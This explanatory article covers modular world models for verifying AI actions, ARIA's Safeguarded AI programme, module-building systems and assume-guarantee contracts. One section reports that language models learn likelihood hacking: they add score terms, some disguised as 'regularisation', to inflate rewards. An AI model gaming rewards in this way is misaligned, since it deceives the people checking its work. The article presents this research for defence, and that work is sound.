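# Compositional World Models Built from Separately Auditable Modules

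## What is a modular world model, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A world model is a mathematical or executable description that predicts what happens in the world after a given action. Engineers have long used such models in aircraft control, and epidemiologists use them to simulate how an infection spreads. Several AI safety proposals would let a powerful AI act only after a check against a world model shows that its actions would stay within agreed limits.

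A modular world model is divided into modules, parts that each describe one mechanism and that people can read, test and replace separately. Each module has an interface, which lists its inputs and outputs and whatever its authors promise about them. The wiring records which module's outputs feed which module's inputs. Joining the modules according to the wiring gives the composite model, which produces the predictions.

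Suppose an AI controls a region's electricity grid. Minute by minute, it chooses which power stations run, when large batteries charge or discharge, and which lines carry the current. Its world model has three modules. The demand module takes the weather, the time of day and the price of electricity, and predicts how much power each district will draw. The power-line module takes that demand and the AI's supply choices, and predicts the load on every line and whether any line will overheat and disconnect. The price module takes demand, available supply and congestion on the lines, and predicts the price for the next interval. That price goes back into the demand module, since some factories and households use less electricity when it is expensive, so the connections between the modules contain a loop. An expert on consumption, a power engineer and a market economist could each review one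 module. In module-level review, they check each module against its own interface and evidence, and nobody examines the composite model.

### What a proof about an AI is worth

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework in which such a model is used. A "guaranteed safe" AI comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on the world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks whether the AI's action or policy (its rule for choosing actions) meets the specification relative to the world model. On the grid, the specification might require that the probability of any hospital losing mains power in the next day stays below a limit set by public authorities. The verifier takes the AI's proposed schedule and looks for a proof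 that it respects the limit. If it finds none, a simpler backup controller runs the grid instead.

Without a world model, the verifier could only establish facts about the AI's inputs and outputs, for instance that it never orders a power station to run above its rated capacity. It could not establish whether a hospital would lose power, because that also depends on how the grid responds to the order. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible.

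The guarantee holds *relative to the world model*, so errors in the model can weaken it even when the proof is flawless. A short calculation in their paper shows by how much. If the specification covers *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000. The formula requires ε to bound the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened so far. If errors may cluster in any way, the safe bound is 1 − *n*ε, which is zero after 1,000 steps for the same ε.

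The proof also doesn't provide ε. Someone has to estimate it from evidence about the real grid, and if the estimate is wrong, the guarantee is wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the harm from a wrong estimate. Operators can ask only for guarantees over short periods, which keeps *n* small, and they can compare incoming data with the model's predictions and hand control to the backup when the two diverge.

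### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no explicit model. Assumptions about the world lie unstated in the training data and in the way engineers built the AI.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can read.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system that generates probabilistic causal models. People test it by seeing whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
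- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly generated with the help of machine learning, that human domain experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics, meaning that they leave out detail but never rule out anything the physics allows.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

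A probabilistic causal model specifies which quantities directly influence which others, and with what probabilities, so that people can work out what would happen if someone intervened on one of them. At Level 2, people test the machine that produces such models, while at Level 3 they read the models themselves. The levels differ more in human labour than in technology. If a language model writes the grid model as a program, Dalrymple and colleagues would place the result at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people have audited it. They expect predictive accuracy to be a main difficulty with such programs.

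Level 3 is hard to reach for human behaviour because there may be no model of it that is both readable and accurate. The proposed solution is to let a module specify a set of possible behaviours and require the verifier to approve a schedule against all of them. The demand module, for example, could allow any response to a price rise within a stated range. The drawback is that if the range is too wide, no schedule may pass. Modules in the same system can also reach different levels. The power-line module could rely on well-established physics and come close to Level 4, while even Level 3 would be a good result for the demand and price modules.

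The definition of Level 3 does not mention parts. The idea of auditing piece by piece appears in the paper's parallel scale for safety specifications, which runs from 0 to 7. At Level 5 of that scale, AI synthesises the parts of a compositional specification and humans audit every part. Modules of world models come up separately, in a remark about Level 4 world models that approximate models can serve as modules of one another to save computation, much as science treats a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. A Level 3 world model whose modules AI writes and people audit one at a time combines these two ideas, but neither comes with an argument that auditing each module is enough to audit the whole model.

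Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) listed two ingredients of a modular world model among the research priorities in *Singapore Consensus*: world models with formal guarantees, and methods for building systems from smaller verified components. They also judged that the techniques of the time could not give strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave. Their statement drew on a conference of more than 100 participants.

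### More model than anyone can read

Level 3 assumes that experts can review the whole model. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), starts from the opposite observation that methods for checking software have not kept up with AI agents, which now produce more of it in an hour than human teams used to produce in months. In one test it cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

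Formal verification has since reached a far larger scale. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take a person 25 years.

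This hardly matters for proofs, because a program can check them without anyone reading them, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code suffice for such a checker. World models have no equivalent checker. A machine can confirm that the demand module runs and that its units agree with those of the price module, but finding out whether households in the region really cut their use when the price doubles requires evidence about those households. Ammann concludes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must still audit. Saxe (2026) is more pessimistic about this remaining task. He argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that specifications never capture exactly what people want, and that nobody can fully verify modern distributed systems, which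 span organisations that do not share their code, without "dangerous simplifications". A grid with its suppliers, traders and millions of customers looks at least as hard to verify.

Testing a model against data helps least in novel situations, where the danger is greatest. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are prone to confident errors in such situations, and they advise designers to assume that these situations will arise, partly because powerful AI will itself create them. Their warning is about models learned from data. Extending it to readable programs written by an AI is an inference, though the AI that writes them is itself a learned system. A demand module with an excellent record over ten ordinary summers could be badly wrong in a heatwave hotter than any of them, or after the AI's own decisions have changed customers' habits. Tests on the ten summers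 would not reveal the fault, but a reader might find it by noticing that the module simply extends a straight line past the last data point.

The proposed solution is for people to still read the model, but in small modules. The power engineer has to understand the power-line module and its interface, but can ignore how the economist's module works inside. Reviewers can work in parallel, and a revised price module needs only one new review, whereas a monolithic model would have to be reread in full. No one person has to keep the whole model in mind, but dividing it does not reduce the total amount of text, so a very large model still needs many reviewers or a lot of reuse.

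The separate reviews justify confidence in the composite model only if two claims are true. The first is that a small flaw in one module causes only a small error in the whole model. This matters because reviewers will sometimes pass a module with a small flaw. The loop in the grid model gives a reason to doubt the claim, since an error in predicted demand changes the predicted price, which changes predicted demand again.

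The other claim is that interactions are visible at the interfaces, meaning that any effect one mechanism has on another passes through a listed input or output. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for ARIA's programme, gives the example of a lockdown during an epidemic, which changes the pattern of demand on the power grid. If the demand module has no input for public-health measures, the composite model will miss this effect even if a reviewer finds every line of the module correct. Many designs also add contracts to the interfaces, which pair an assumption about the inputs with a guarantee that holds when the assumption does.

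### ARIA's programme and its change of course

ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. Dalrymple, lead author on the framework above, was its first director. His plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and hold the agent to agreed limits. World models were to be the "root of trust" for this system. Dalrymple wrote that teams of humans must therefore audit them, in a language that people can understand and formal methods can handle. He wanted a demonstration in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, and he named balancing electricity grids as a candidate.

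ARIA has dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part, which was to have received £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities the team would have developed seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools. It then cancelled its planned second call for applications in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity.

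The reasons for this second change were partly political. The programme had set out to show a safer way of deploying AI than general chat access, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page acknowledges that the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available had proved false. Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as technical adviser. She added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and she redirected the programme towards making society more resilient.

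The common modelling language remained, and its scope grew. Engineers describe power lines with differential equations, demand with probability distributions and markets with rules, and a composite model has to join all of these. Ammann's thesis calls for a "meta-ontology", a shared mathematical foundation in which specialists can express, combine and refine their own modelling languages. It should handle discrete and continuous states, as well as dynamics that are deterministic, random or constrained only to a set of possibilities, and it should distinguish uncertainty that can be given a probability from uncertainty that can't. The programme is trying to build this with category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures compose. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model that Edgar Codd devised for databases in 1970. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the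 theorists intend to produce a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. By September 2026 some of their projects had closed and others were still running.

A second line of work is to build tools for the auditors. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, trace where a particular modelling choice came from, and direct reviewers' limited attention to where it matters most. If these tools work, a small team could audit the output of a much larger fleet of AI agents. She acknowledges that how much the agents can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

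The newest funding has gone to cybersecurity rather than world models. By late November 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page also has a rolling call for more projects, in which teams work in eight-week sprints and a red team attacks each verified system. This work will provide plenty of evidence about proofs at scale but little about world models. When Dalrymple and colleagues sketched how their framework would apply to translating code, the world model consisted only of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

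Ammann still lists grid modelling as a possible application. For scientific models, where the evidence is mixed and the causes uncertain, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a much weaker target, because the demand, power-line and price modules could agree with one another and all be wrong about the region.

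## How do AI systems build world models out of modules?

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), compares two ways developers can get a world model from a language model. The language model can predict every next state itself, or it can write a program once that a computer runs to make the predictions. Reviewers can read the world model only if it is a program. According to the survey, developers check such programs with tests made for one domain at a time, so there is no general standard for what counts as a correct program.

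A program of this kind doesn't have to have modules. WorldCoder, an early system, writes a single program for everything. Two of the methods below have a language model write separate modules, one splits an existing model into modules, and one restricts the language modules can be written in.

### Hundreds of small programs with fitted weights

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns to predict video games and tests it on two Atari games: Pong, a simple form of table tennis, and Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key. The system works from a list of the objects in each frame, with their positions and velocities, rather than from pixels. An object detector produces these lists, and the researchers had to patch it by hand for each game.

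A module is a short Python program that describes one causal rule. One module might set the player's horizontal velocity to −2 when the action is LEFT and the player is on a platform. Another might remove the player on contact with a skull. The system builds its model in four steps:

1. It receives a recording of less than a minute of play. The recording only has to show how the game works, and the one for Montezuma's Revenge never scores a point.
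2. GPT-4o takes a few frames at a time, suggests in plain English what might have caused each change, and turns each suggestion into a program.
3. An optimiser fits one weight per program, all at once, to give the recorded frames the highest possible probability.
4. The system deletes every program with a weight below 0.01. When the agent plays and collects new frames, steps 2 to 4 start again.

The composite model multiplies the modules' predictions:

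p(next observation | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × … × pₙ^θₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that module *i* gives to the next observation, and θᵢ is the module's weight. The sign ∝ means the system rescales the products so they add up to one. Each module is an ordinary program that sets a definite value, so the system creates probabilities by putting most of the probability on that value and a little on every other value. Where a program sets nothing, the system spreads the probability evenly, so the module has no influence on the product.

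PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and wrongly let the player fly. Using PoE-World's model, a planning program collected the key, worth 100 points, both in the original level and in a rearranged one for which the system had no demonstration. Every other method scored zero on both levels, including PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, after 20 million training steps. However, the score of 100 allows three planning runs per model. Single runs succeeded five times out of nine on the original level and four out of nine on the rearranged one.

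In Pong games played to 21 points, PoE-World lost by about 12 points on average, WorldCoder lost by 17, and PPO trained for 20 million steps won by 17. On random test frames from Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31% of the time. A model with that accuracy can still be good enough to find a key, but it is much too inaccurate to support a safety guarantee.

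A reviewer can read each module, but the text doesn't show how much the module influences the composite model. Suppose the velocity can only be −2 or 0. Module A gives these values probabilities of 90% and 10%, and module B gives them 10% and 90%. If A has weight 1 and B has weight 0.5, the composite model gives −2 a probability of 75%. If B's weight rises to 2, that probability falls to 10%, even though A hasn't changed. Such a shift can happen whenever the optimiser refits the weights to new data. A low weight doesn't show that a module is wrong. When two modules are identical, only the sum of their weights matters, so the optimiser can divide it between them in any way. Joint fitting can also preserve two faulty modules whose errors cancel.

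Two design choices limit the problem. First, each module affects only one attribute of one type of object, and the system rescales the probabilities for each attribute separately. The modules for the player's horizontal velocity therefore interact only with one another, so a reviewer could review them and their weights as a group. If only one module in the group applies to a situation, the reviewer can judge it alone, because the value it gives the highest probability stays the most likely under any positive weight. Second, modules read the game's history directly and share no hidden variables. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that every new shared variable would change the inputs of every module.

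The system also learns "hard constraints", which rule out impossible scenes, such as one in which a climbing player is not in line with the rope. These constraints span the groups, since each can involve several objects. Without them, planning succeeded in only two runs in nine on each level.

### Small worlds joined by bridges

In PoE-World, the language model has to infer the rules from a recording, whereas OpenWorld, a software framework, starts with rules that a person has written down. Each OpenWorld module is a complete small world. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person declares the state (named quantities such as stocks and prices), the possible actions, the rules in plain language, and some invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. The language model writes only the transition program, which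 takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

OpenWorld accepts the program if it passes these tests:

- The program parses and has the required inputs and outputs.
- It runs in a sandbox on a set of trial states without breaking an invariant.
- Optionally, a second language model compares it with the written rules and finds no fault.

The tests check only that a program respects the invariants, so a program can pass without following the rules. In one experiment with a very small language model, every program eventually passed, but the accepted programs were right on an average of only 65% of test cases.

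A reviewer could check the accepted programs quickly. One simulates a software team in about a dozen lines. Shipping a feature shortens the team's backlog and adds technical debt, and the program then adds one bug for every four units of debt. Schwoebel and colleagues compared programs for three such worlds with hand-written reference versions. The programs matched the references exactly in all 24 runs of 20 steps. When the same language model predicted each state itself, it made at least one mistake in every run. A planner that used the generated program for the software team scored 7.5, the same as one that used the true rules. A simple heuristic with no model scored 5.0, and planning with the language model's own predictions scored zero.

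These are easy conditions, because the language model was given the rules. When it was given only recorded transitions, its programs were right on 43% of test cases, and a model four times as large did no better. The recordings came from random actions, which rarely built up enough debt to show how debt turns into bugs. The researchers then chose actions that would best distinguish between 108 candidate rules. This identified the true rule after 11 steps on average, while random actions never identified it in two of the five cases. A demand module written from records of ordinary summers would have the same problem, and nobody can create a heatwave to collect the missing data.

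Schwoebel and colleagues mainly use their worlds to train other language models. Practice on 60 simulated medical specialties raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37% to 66% on 20 specialties it had not seen. A 32-billion-parameter model gained only three points, which is within the margin of error. When the researchers corrupted the training answers in a harder version of the task, the benefit disappeared. An undetected error in a world's rules could therefore spread to every model trained in that world.

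The method breaks down when a model has to write one large program. A model with 7 billion parameters got every test case right with four interacting rules, but only 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. Nearly all the programs in the paper were written by models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a laptop. Only the experiment with recorded transitions also used models with 20 and 30 billion. Frontier models, which can rebuild whole software toolkits, should handle far more than eight rules, though probably not an unlimited number.

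OpenWorld's remedy is composition. A composite world keeps the state of each child world in its own compartment. At each step it takes out one compartment, runs the child's program unchanged, and puts the result back. Three kinds of connector link the children:

- A bridge is a small transition program that works on the states of two children at once. It has to pass the same acceptance tests as any other program.
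- An aggregator calculates totals from the children's states.
- A route lets agents move from one child to another, and can charge a toll or refuse passage.

A composite can itself be a child of a larger composite. In one experiment, the researchers divided a system of 20 rules into four sectors of four rules each and four bridges of one rule each, so eight short requests to the language model replaced one long one. They state that composition reduces the drop in accuracy, but defer the figures to a companion paper.

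In this design, much of the wiring is code. If the electricity grid's demand and price modules were OpenWorld worlds, a bridge would have to carry the price back to demand. A reviewer could read all of the demand program without learning that a bridge changes its state afterwards. The bridges therefore need their own reviewers, who must understand both of the worlds a bridge connects.

Assembly is also hard for much stronger models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can build working 3D worlds. Even with all the components, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 struggled to arrange them into a physically valid whole when called directly. Only models running inside an agent harness, software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps, did relatively well. The directly called models were generally better at setting up the right initial state than at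 producing the right behaviour afterwards.

People assembled models in a similar way before language models could write them. *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modelling* (Libkind, Baas and colleagues, 2022) builds epidemic models from parts that different specialists can own and revise. Each part is a diagram of populations, such as susceptible and infected people, and the processes that move people between them. To join two parts, modellers declare that a population in one is the same as a population in the other. The software adds up the effects of both parts on the shared population. For example, an infection part and a vaccination part can both reduce the number of susceptible people, even though neither contains code about the other.

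### Splitting a model that already exists

An AI developer may already have a large world model with no modules at all. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, worked out mathematically when such a model comes apart and where to cut it. They represent the model as a transducer, a device that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs and keeps a memory in between. A table of probabilities defines it completely:

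T(y, r′ | x, r) = probability of output y and next memory r′, given input x and present memory r

The transducer applies this table at every time step. If one transducer's outputs feed another, the two form a larger transducer. Multiplying the entries of the two smaller tables gives the larger transducer's table, and its memory states are all the possible pairs of one state from each smaller transducer.

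A simple example is an agent that can move up, down, left or right on a three-by-three grid. One module tracks the agent's horizontal position, adding one when it moves right and subtracting one when it moves left, except at the edges. A second module does the same for the vertical position. A reviewer could check these movement rules in a minute. A third module uses both positions to calculate the reward. Splitting the model this way makes it only slightly smaller on a grid of this size, but on a 100-by-100 grid, a monolithic model has to distinguish 10,000 positions, while each position module has to distinguish only 100.

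To find such modules in an unlabelled model, Boyd and colleagues define a measure called Intransducibility. It takes a set of proposed inputs X, outputs Y and memory variables R, and adds up the following quantity over all time steps *t*:

I(future Y and R ; past X, Y and R | present R, future X)

The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one set of variables reveals about another. The sum is zero exactly when the memory R holds everything the module needs from the past. In that case, the past reveals nothing more about the future once the present memory and the future inputs are known.

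The splitting procedure looks for the smallest group of outputs and memory variables that scores zero with all the other observable variables as its inputs, and checks that the remainder can run on its own. It then removes the group as a module and repeats the search on the remainder until it can't remove any more groups. When several groups tie for smallest, different choices can lead to different sets of modules.

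Boyd and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a solar-powered Mars rover. The procedure separates the navigation module first, because the camera images depend only on the rover's movements and position. Battery and temperature form a single module, because the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature and the heater that controls the temperature depends on the battery. The weather forms another module. Once the modules are known, a reviewer can sometimes leave modules out without losing accuracy. For a daytime drive to a nearby waypoint, the navigation module is enough.

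When the memory variables are hidden, a second measure, Acausality, serves a similar purpose using only inputs and outputs. It is zero if past outputs add no information about future inputs beyond what past inputs provide. A positive value means the supposed outputs may be influencing the supposed inputs.

That test also shows the theory's main restriction, which is that it covers only feedforward networks, where influence runs one way. Boyd and colleagues leave feedback for future work. In the grid model's loop, past prices would normally help to predict future demand, so the procedure would return price and demand as a single module, which an economist and an expert on consumption would then have to review together. This is a sensible result if the loop is strong, but the procedure might hardly divide a model with many loops at all.

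The procedure is also hard to apply in practice, because it needs either the model's full probability distribution or enough data to estimate it. Dependences estimated from limited data are almost never exactly zero, so someone has to decide how small a dependence to ignore. The reviewer then receives a set of variables and a table of probabilities for each module. In the rover example, the variables already have names such as "battery voltage", but if the original model is a neural network, someone must first find out what its internal variables stand for.

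### A language that prevents false scores

Developers who let an AI write many candidate modules need a way to choose between them. A natural method is to reward the program that gives real data the highest probability. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models learn to cheat on this reward. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme supports the researchers' work.

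The modules in the study are probabilistic programs with three special operations. "Sample" draws a random value, "observe" adds the log probability of a data point under a given distribution to the program's score, and "score" adds any number the programmer chooses. For example, a program that models a fair coin gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. If the programmer inserts a line that adds the logarithm of 4 to the score, each "probability" becomes 2. This raises the program's score without improving its predictions.

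Observing a data point twice can have the same effect. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a height of about 4 at its peak. If a program observes a measurement at the peak twice, it multiplies 4 by 4 and reports about 16, and the area under its curve is about 2.8 instead of 1. Karwowski and colleagues call a program a likelihood hack if the probabilities it reports for all possible data don't add up to one. PoE-World also multiplies probabilities, but it rescales them afterwards.

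In the main experiment, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to write programs in PyMC, a Python library. The data consisted of three coin flips, so the researchers could add up a program's probabilities over all eight possible outcomes. They trained the model twice, for just under 30 steps each time, with about 800 programs per step. By step 5, one of the eight programs they checked in each run was a hack. An honest program's score is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be above zero. Some generated programs scored between 7 and 20, and a score of 7 would correspond to a probability of about 1,100.

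Only 106 of about 34,600 working programs scored above zero, but the trend was in the wrong direction. Extra score terms appeared in about 4% of working programs, while untrained models produced exploits of any kind less than 1% of the time. Some added lines had labels such as "regularisation", the name of a legitimate statistical technique, which could easily mislead a hurried reviewer.

The remedy is a smaller language with three rules:

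- A program must observe each data point exactly once, and can't use it for anything else beforehand.
- The "score" operation does not exist.
- A program can't add two distributions together without rescaling the result.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that no program in this language can be a likelihood hack. Each observation contributes one proper probability, conditional on the data points before it, and the product of these probabilities sums to one over all possible data. The program with the highest expected score is therefore the one whose predictions are closest to the true distribution of the data, by a standard measure of distance. A compiler can enforce the rules before the program runs, so reviewers don't have to look for likelihood hacks.

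The researchers also wrote checkers for two languages in real use. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted a legitimate program, but it can miss exploits because Python programs can alter themselves while they run. The checker for Stan, a stricter statistical language, follows the theory more closely. Of 1,163 existing Stan models, 62% fit its rules with at most minor changes, and the researchers project that two additions would raise this to almost 80%. Some of the remaining models have good reasons for using operations the checker forbids, such as encoding expert knowledge.

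A module can follow the rules and still be wrong. For example, a demand module in which price has no effect on consumption can have proper probabilities. Honest scoring will favour the better of two candidates only if the test data include situations in which they differ. The theorem also doesn't cover numerical faults such as overflow. In more complex models, software can only approximate the score, and an AI could learn to exploit the approximation.

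Modules that pass the check separately can fail it when combined. The demand module and the price module might each observe the same meter reading once, which the check allows, but a program that combined them would use the reading twice and break the first rule. The checker therefore has to examine the combined program, unless the interfaces record which module may observe each data point.

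## What must an interface say so that modules can be checked one at a time?

Interfaces in ordinary software often declare little more than data types. In the grid model, the demand module's output and the power-line module's input might both have the type "a number, in megawatts", so a compiler would accept the connection. But suppose the power-line module relies on an approximation that works only up to 950 MW. Above that, it may report every line as safe when some would overheat. The type doesn't include this limit, so the expert on consumption has no reason to object when the demand module predicts 1,000 MW. The power engineer knows the limit but has no reason to ask how high demand can go.

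Companies that assemble cars and aircraft from suppliers' parts have the same problem. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) argues that interfaces must describe behaviour, "not only type properties". Designers of one part make assumptions about the others, and nobody can test those assumptions unless they are written down. Specifications for suppliers often leave out how other parts fail, or how parts interfere with one another through shared resources. These gaps tend to surface late, when the parts are put together. In a 2008 industry survey reproduced in the paper, 63% of integration and testing tasks in the automotive sector ran late, compared with 30% of architecture and specification tasks.

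### Contracts

One approach is to put a contract on each interface, with an assumption about the inputs and a guarantee about the outputs. A module satisfies its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption holds. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) uses this definition and develops the theory with computer-checked proofs. Suppose the demand module's contract is "when the temperature is at most 38 °C, demand is at most 900 MW". The module breaks this contract only if it predicts more than 900 MW at 38 °C or below, so at 40 °C it may predict any demand.

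Someone outside a module has to show that the module's assumptions hold, because the module can't enforce them. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of a keyboard whose designers can assume that nobody presses two keys at once but can't prevent it. The keyboard's guarantee lapses whenever someone presses two at once. Similarly, the demand module relies on the temperature staying below 38 °C but can't control it.

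Computer scientists first used this kind of reasoning for programs that run one after another. In Floyd–Hoare logic, which dates from the 1960s, a program has a precondition and a postcondition, and two programs can run in sequence if the first one's postcondition implies the second one's precondition. Bertrand Meyer later popularised the idea among software engineers as "design by contract". Modules of a world model run side by side and keep exchanging values, so they are harder to reason about. Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985) introduced assume-guarantee reasoning for such systems.

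The motive for checking modules separately was the size of the combined system. Grumberg and Long (1994) explain that the number of states in a system generally grows exponentially with the number of processes running in parallel. Three modules with 1,000 states each have a billion joint states. Checking them separately means examining 3,000 states, plus the work needed to show that the modules fit together.

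Abadi and Lamport stated what "fit together" means. Their Composition Principle concludes that the whole system satisfies its contract if three conditions hold:

- Each module keeps its guarantee when its own assumption holds.
- If the system's assumption holds and every module keeps its guarantee, then every module's assumption holds.
- If every module keeps its guarantee, the system keeps its guarantee.

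An auditor has to look inside a module only to check the condition about that module's own guarantee. The auditor can check the other conditions by comparing the modules' contracts, without reading any code.

### The rule in symbols

In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) turned this principle into a rule for many kinds of model, including deterministic, random and continuous ones. In the simplest version, each module is a Moore machine, which has a state *s* and two functions. The update function *u* computes the next state from the current state and an input *i*, and the view function *v* computes the output from the current state.

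The author of a module supplies three conditions: α says which inputs the module assumes, γ says which outputs it guarantees, and φ says which of its internal states count as safe. With ⇒ standing for "implies", the module passes if these statements are true for every state and input:

φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

The module must start in a safe state. From any safe state, it must move only to safe states as long as its assumption holds, and every safe state must produce an output that meets the guarantee.

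The wiring has a check of its own. Let *o* stand for the outputs of all the modules together and *a* for the input from outside. The wiring determines which inputs each module receives and which outputs leave the composite model. It passes if these statements are true for every *o* and *a*:

all inner guarantees hold for o, and the outer assumption holds for a ⇒ every inner assumption holds

all inner guarantees hold for o ⇒ the outer guarantee holds

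If every module and the wiring pass their checks, the composite model satisfies the outer contract. It can then serve as a module in a larger model, whose reviewers need to see only that contract. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) points out that the standard way of combining contracts connects two variables only if they have the same name, so an output called "demand" would not reach an input called "load". A wiring diagram records each connection explicitly, so it can connect variables with different names.

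The safe states φ don't appear in the wiring check, so a module's author can rewrite its insides as long as the new version meets the same contract. Finding φ can be difficult because the guarantee alone may not be enough. Suppose the demand module also tracks how much heat has built up in the region's buildings. Demand may be below 900 MW now but exceed it in the next step if the buildings are hot, so φ must limit the stored heat as well. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that gives each component its own condition of this kind. The method links two components through a "bridge formula", which is the guarantee of one and the assumption of the other.

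Capucci and Myers add a second rule that could save reviewers work. If a detailed module behaves exactly like a simpler one when its extra detail is ignored, a certificate for the simpler module also applies to the detailed one. For example, a reviewer could check a demand module that tracks ten districts, and the result would also cover a version that tracks every household, provided the household figures always add up to the district figures.

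### A grid that passes and a grid that fails

To see the rule at work, leave out the price module for now and hold the AI's proposed schedule fixed. The remaining contracts are:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Demand module | Temperature is at most 38 °C | Demand is at most 900 MW |
| Power-line module | Demand is at most 950 MW | No line is overloaded |
| Composite model | Temperature is at most 38 °C | No line is overloaded |

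Suppose the demand module calculates the next demand as the average of the current demand and a target, which is 500 MW plus 10 MW per degree Celsius. At 38 °C the target is 880 MW. If current demand is at most 900 MW, the next demand is at most (900 + 880) / 2 = 890 MW, so the module stays in its safe states and passes. Suppose the busiest line in the power-line module carries a fifth of total demand and has a limit of 190 MW. At 950 MW of demand it carries exactly 190 MW, so this module passes too.

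The wiring check takes three comparisons. The outer assumption about temperature is the same as the demand module's. The demand module guarantees demand of at most 900 MW, which satisfies the power-line module's assumption of at most 950 MW. The power-line module's guarantee is the same as the outer one. The composite model therefore never predicts an overload at 38 °C or below.

Suppose a developer loosens the demand module's guarantee to 1,000 MW and widens its safe states to match. The module still passes, since (1,000 + 880) / 2 is 940. The power-line module hasn't changed, so it passes too. But the wiring check fails, because demand of at most 1,000 MW doesn't imply demand of at most 950 MW. Reviewers who checked each module separately would correctly pass both and miss this failure.

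The check fails because the contract has become too weak to prove that demand stays at or below 900 MW, not because the composite model predicts an overload. The demand program hasn't changed, and if demand starts at 900 MW or less, it still never rises above 900 MW. The author can restore the stronger guarantee, or the AI can propose a schedule that sends less power down the busiest line, which might allow the power-line module to pass with a limit of 1,000 MW.

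In this example the wiring check compares a few numbers. In a large model it would have to compare logical statements about many variables, and people would need software to do that. Capucci and Myers concentrate on the mathematics and leave practical tools to future work.

Many modules will also give probabilities instead of firm limits. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, handles this by calculating the probability that a simulated run satisfies a contract. This probability can be misleadingly high, because a run in which the assumption is false counts as a success. For example, if only 2% of simulated days are above 35 °C, the contract "when the temperature is above 35 °C, demand is at most 950 MW" holds on at least 98% of them whatever the module predicts. Small probabilities of failure also add up across contracts, as they do across time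 steps.

Joining random modules also requires specifying how their random draws relate. In the framework of Capucci and Myers, modules running in parallel draw independently. If a module for demand and a module for power-station breakdowns each drew their own weather, the composite model would underestimate how often hot days cause high demand and breakdowns at once. The weather should therefore be a shared input. Modules can also share an unknown parameter, such as the proportion of homes with air conditioning. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) extends assume-guarantee rules to this case and tracks dependencies between the parameters of different modules.

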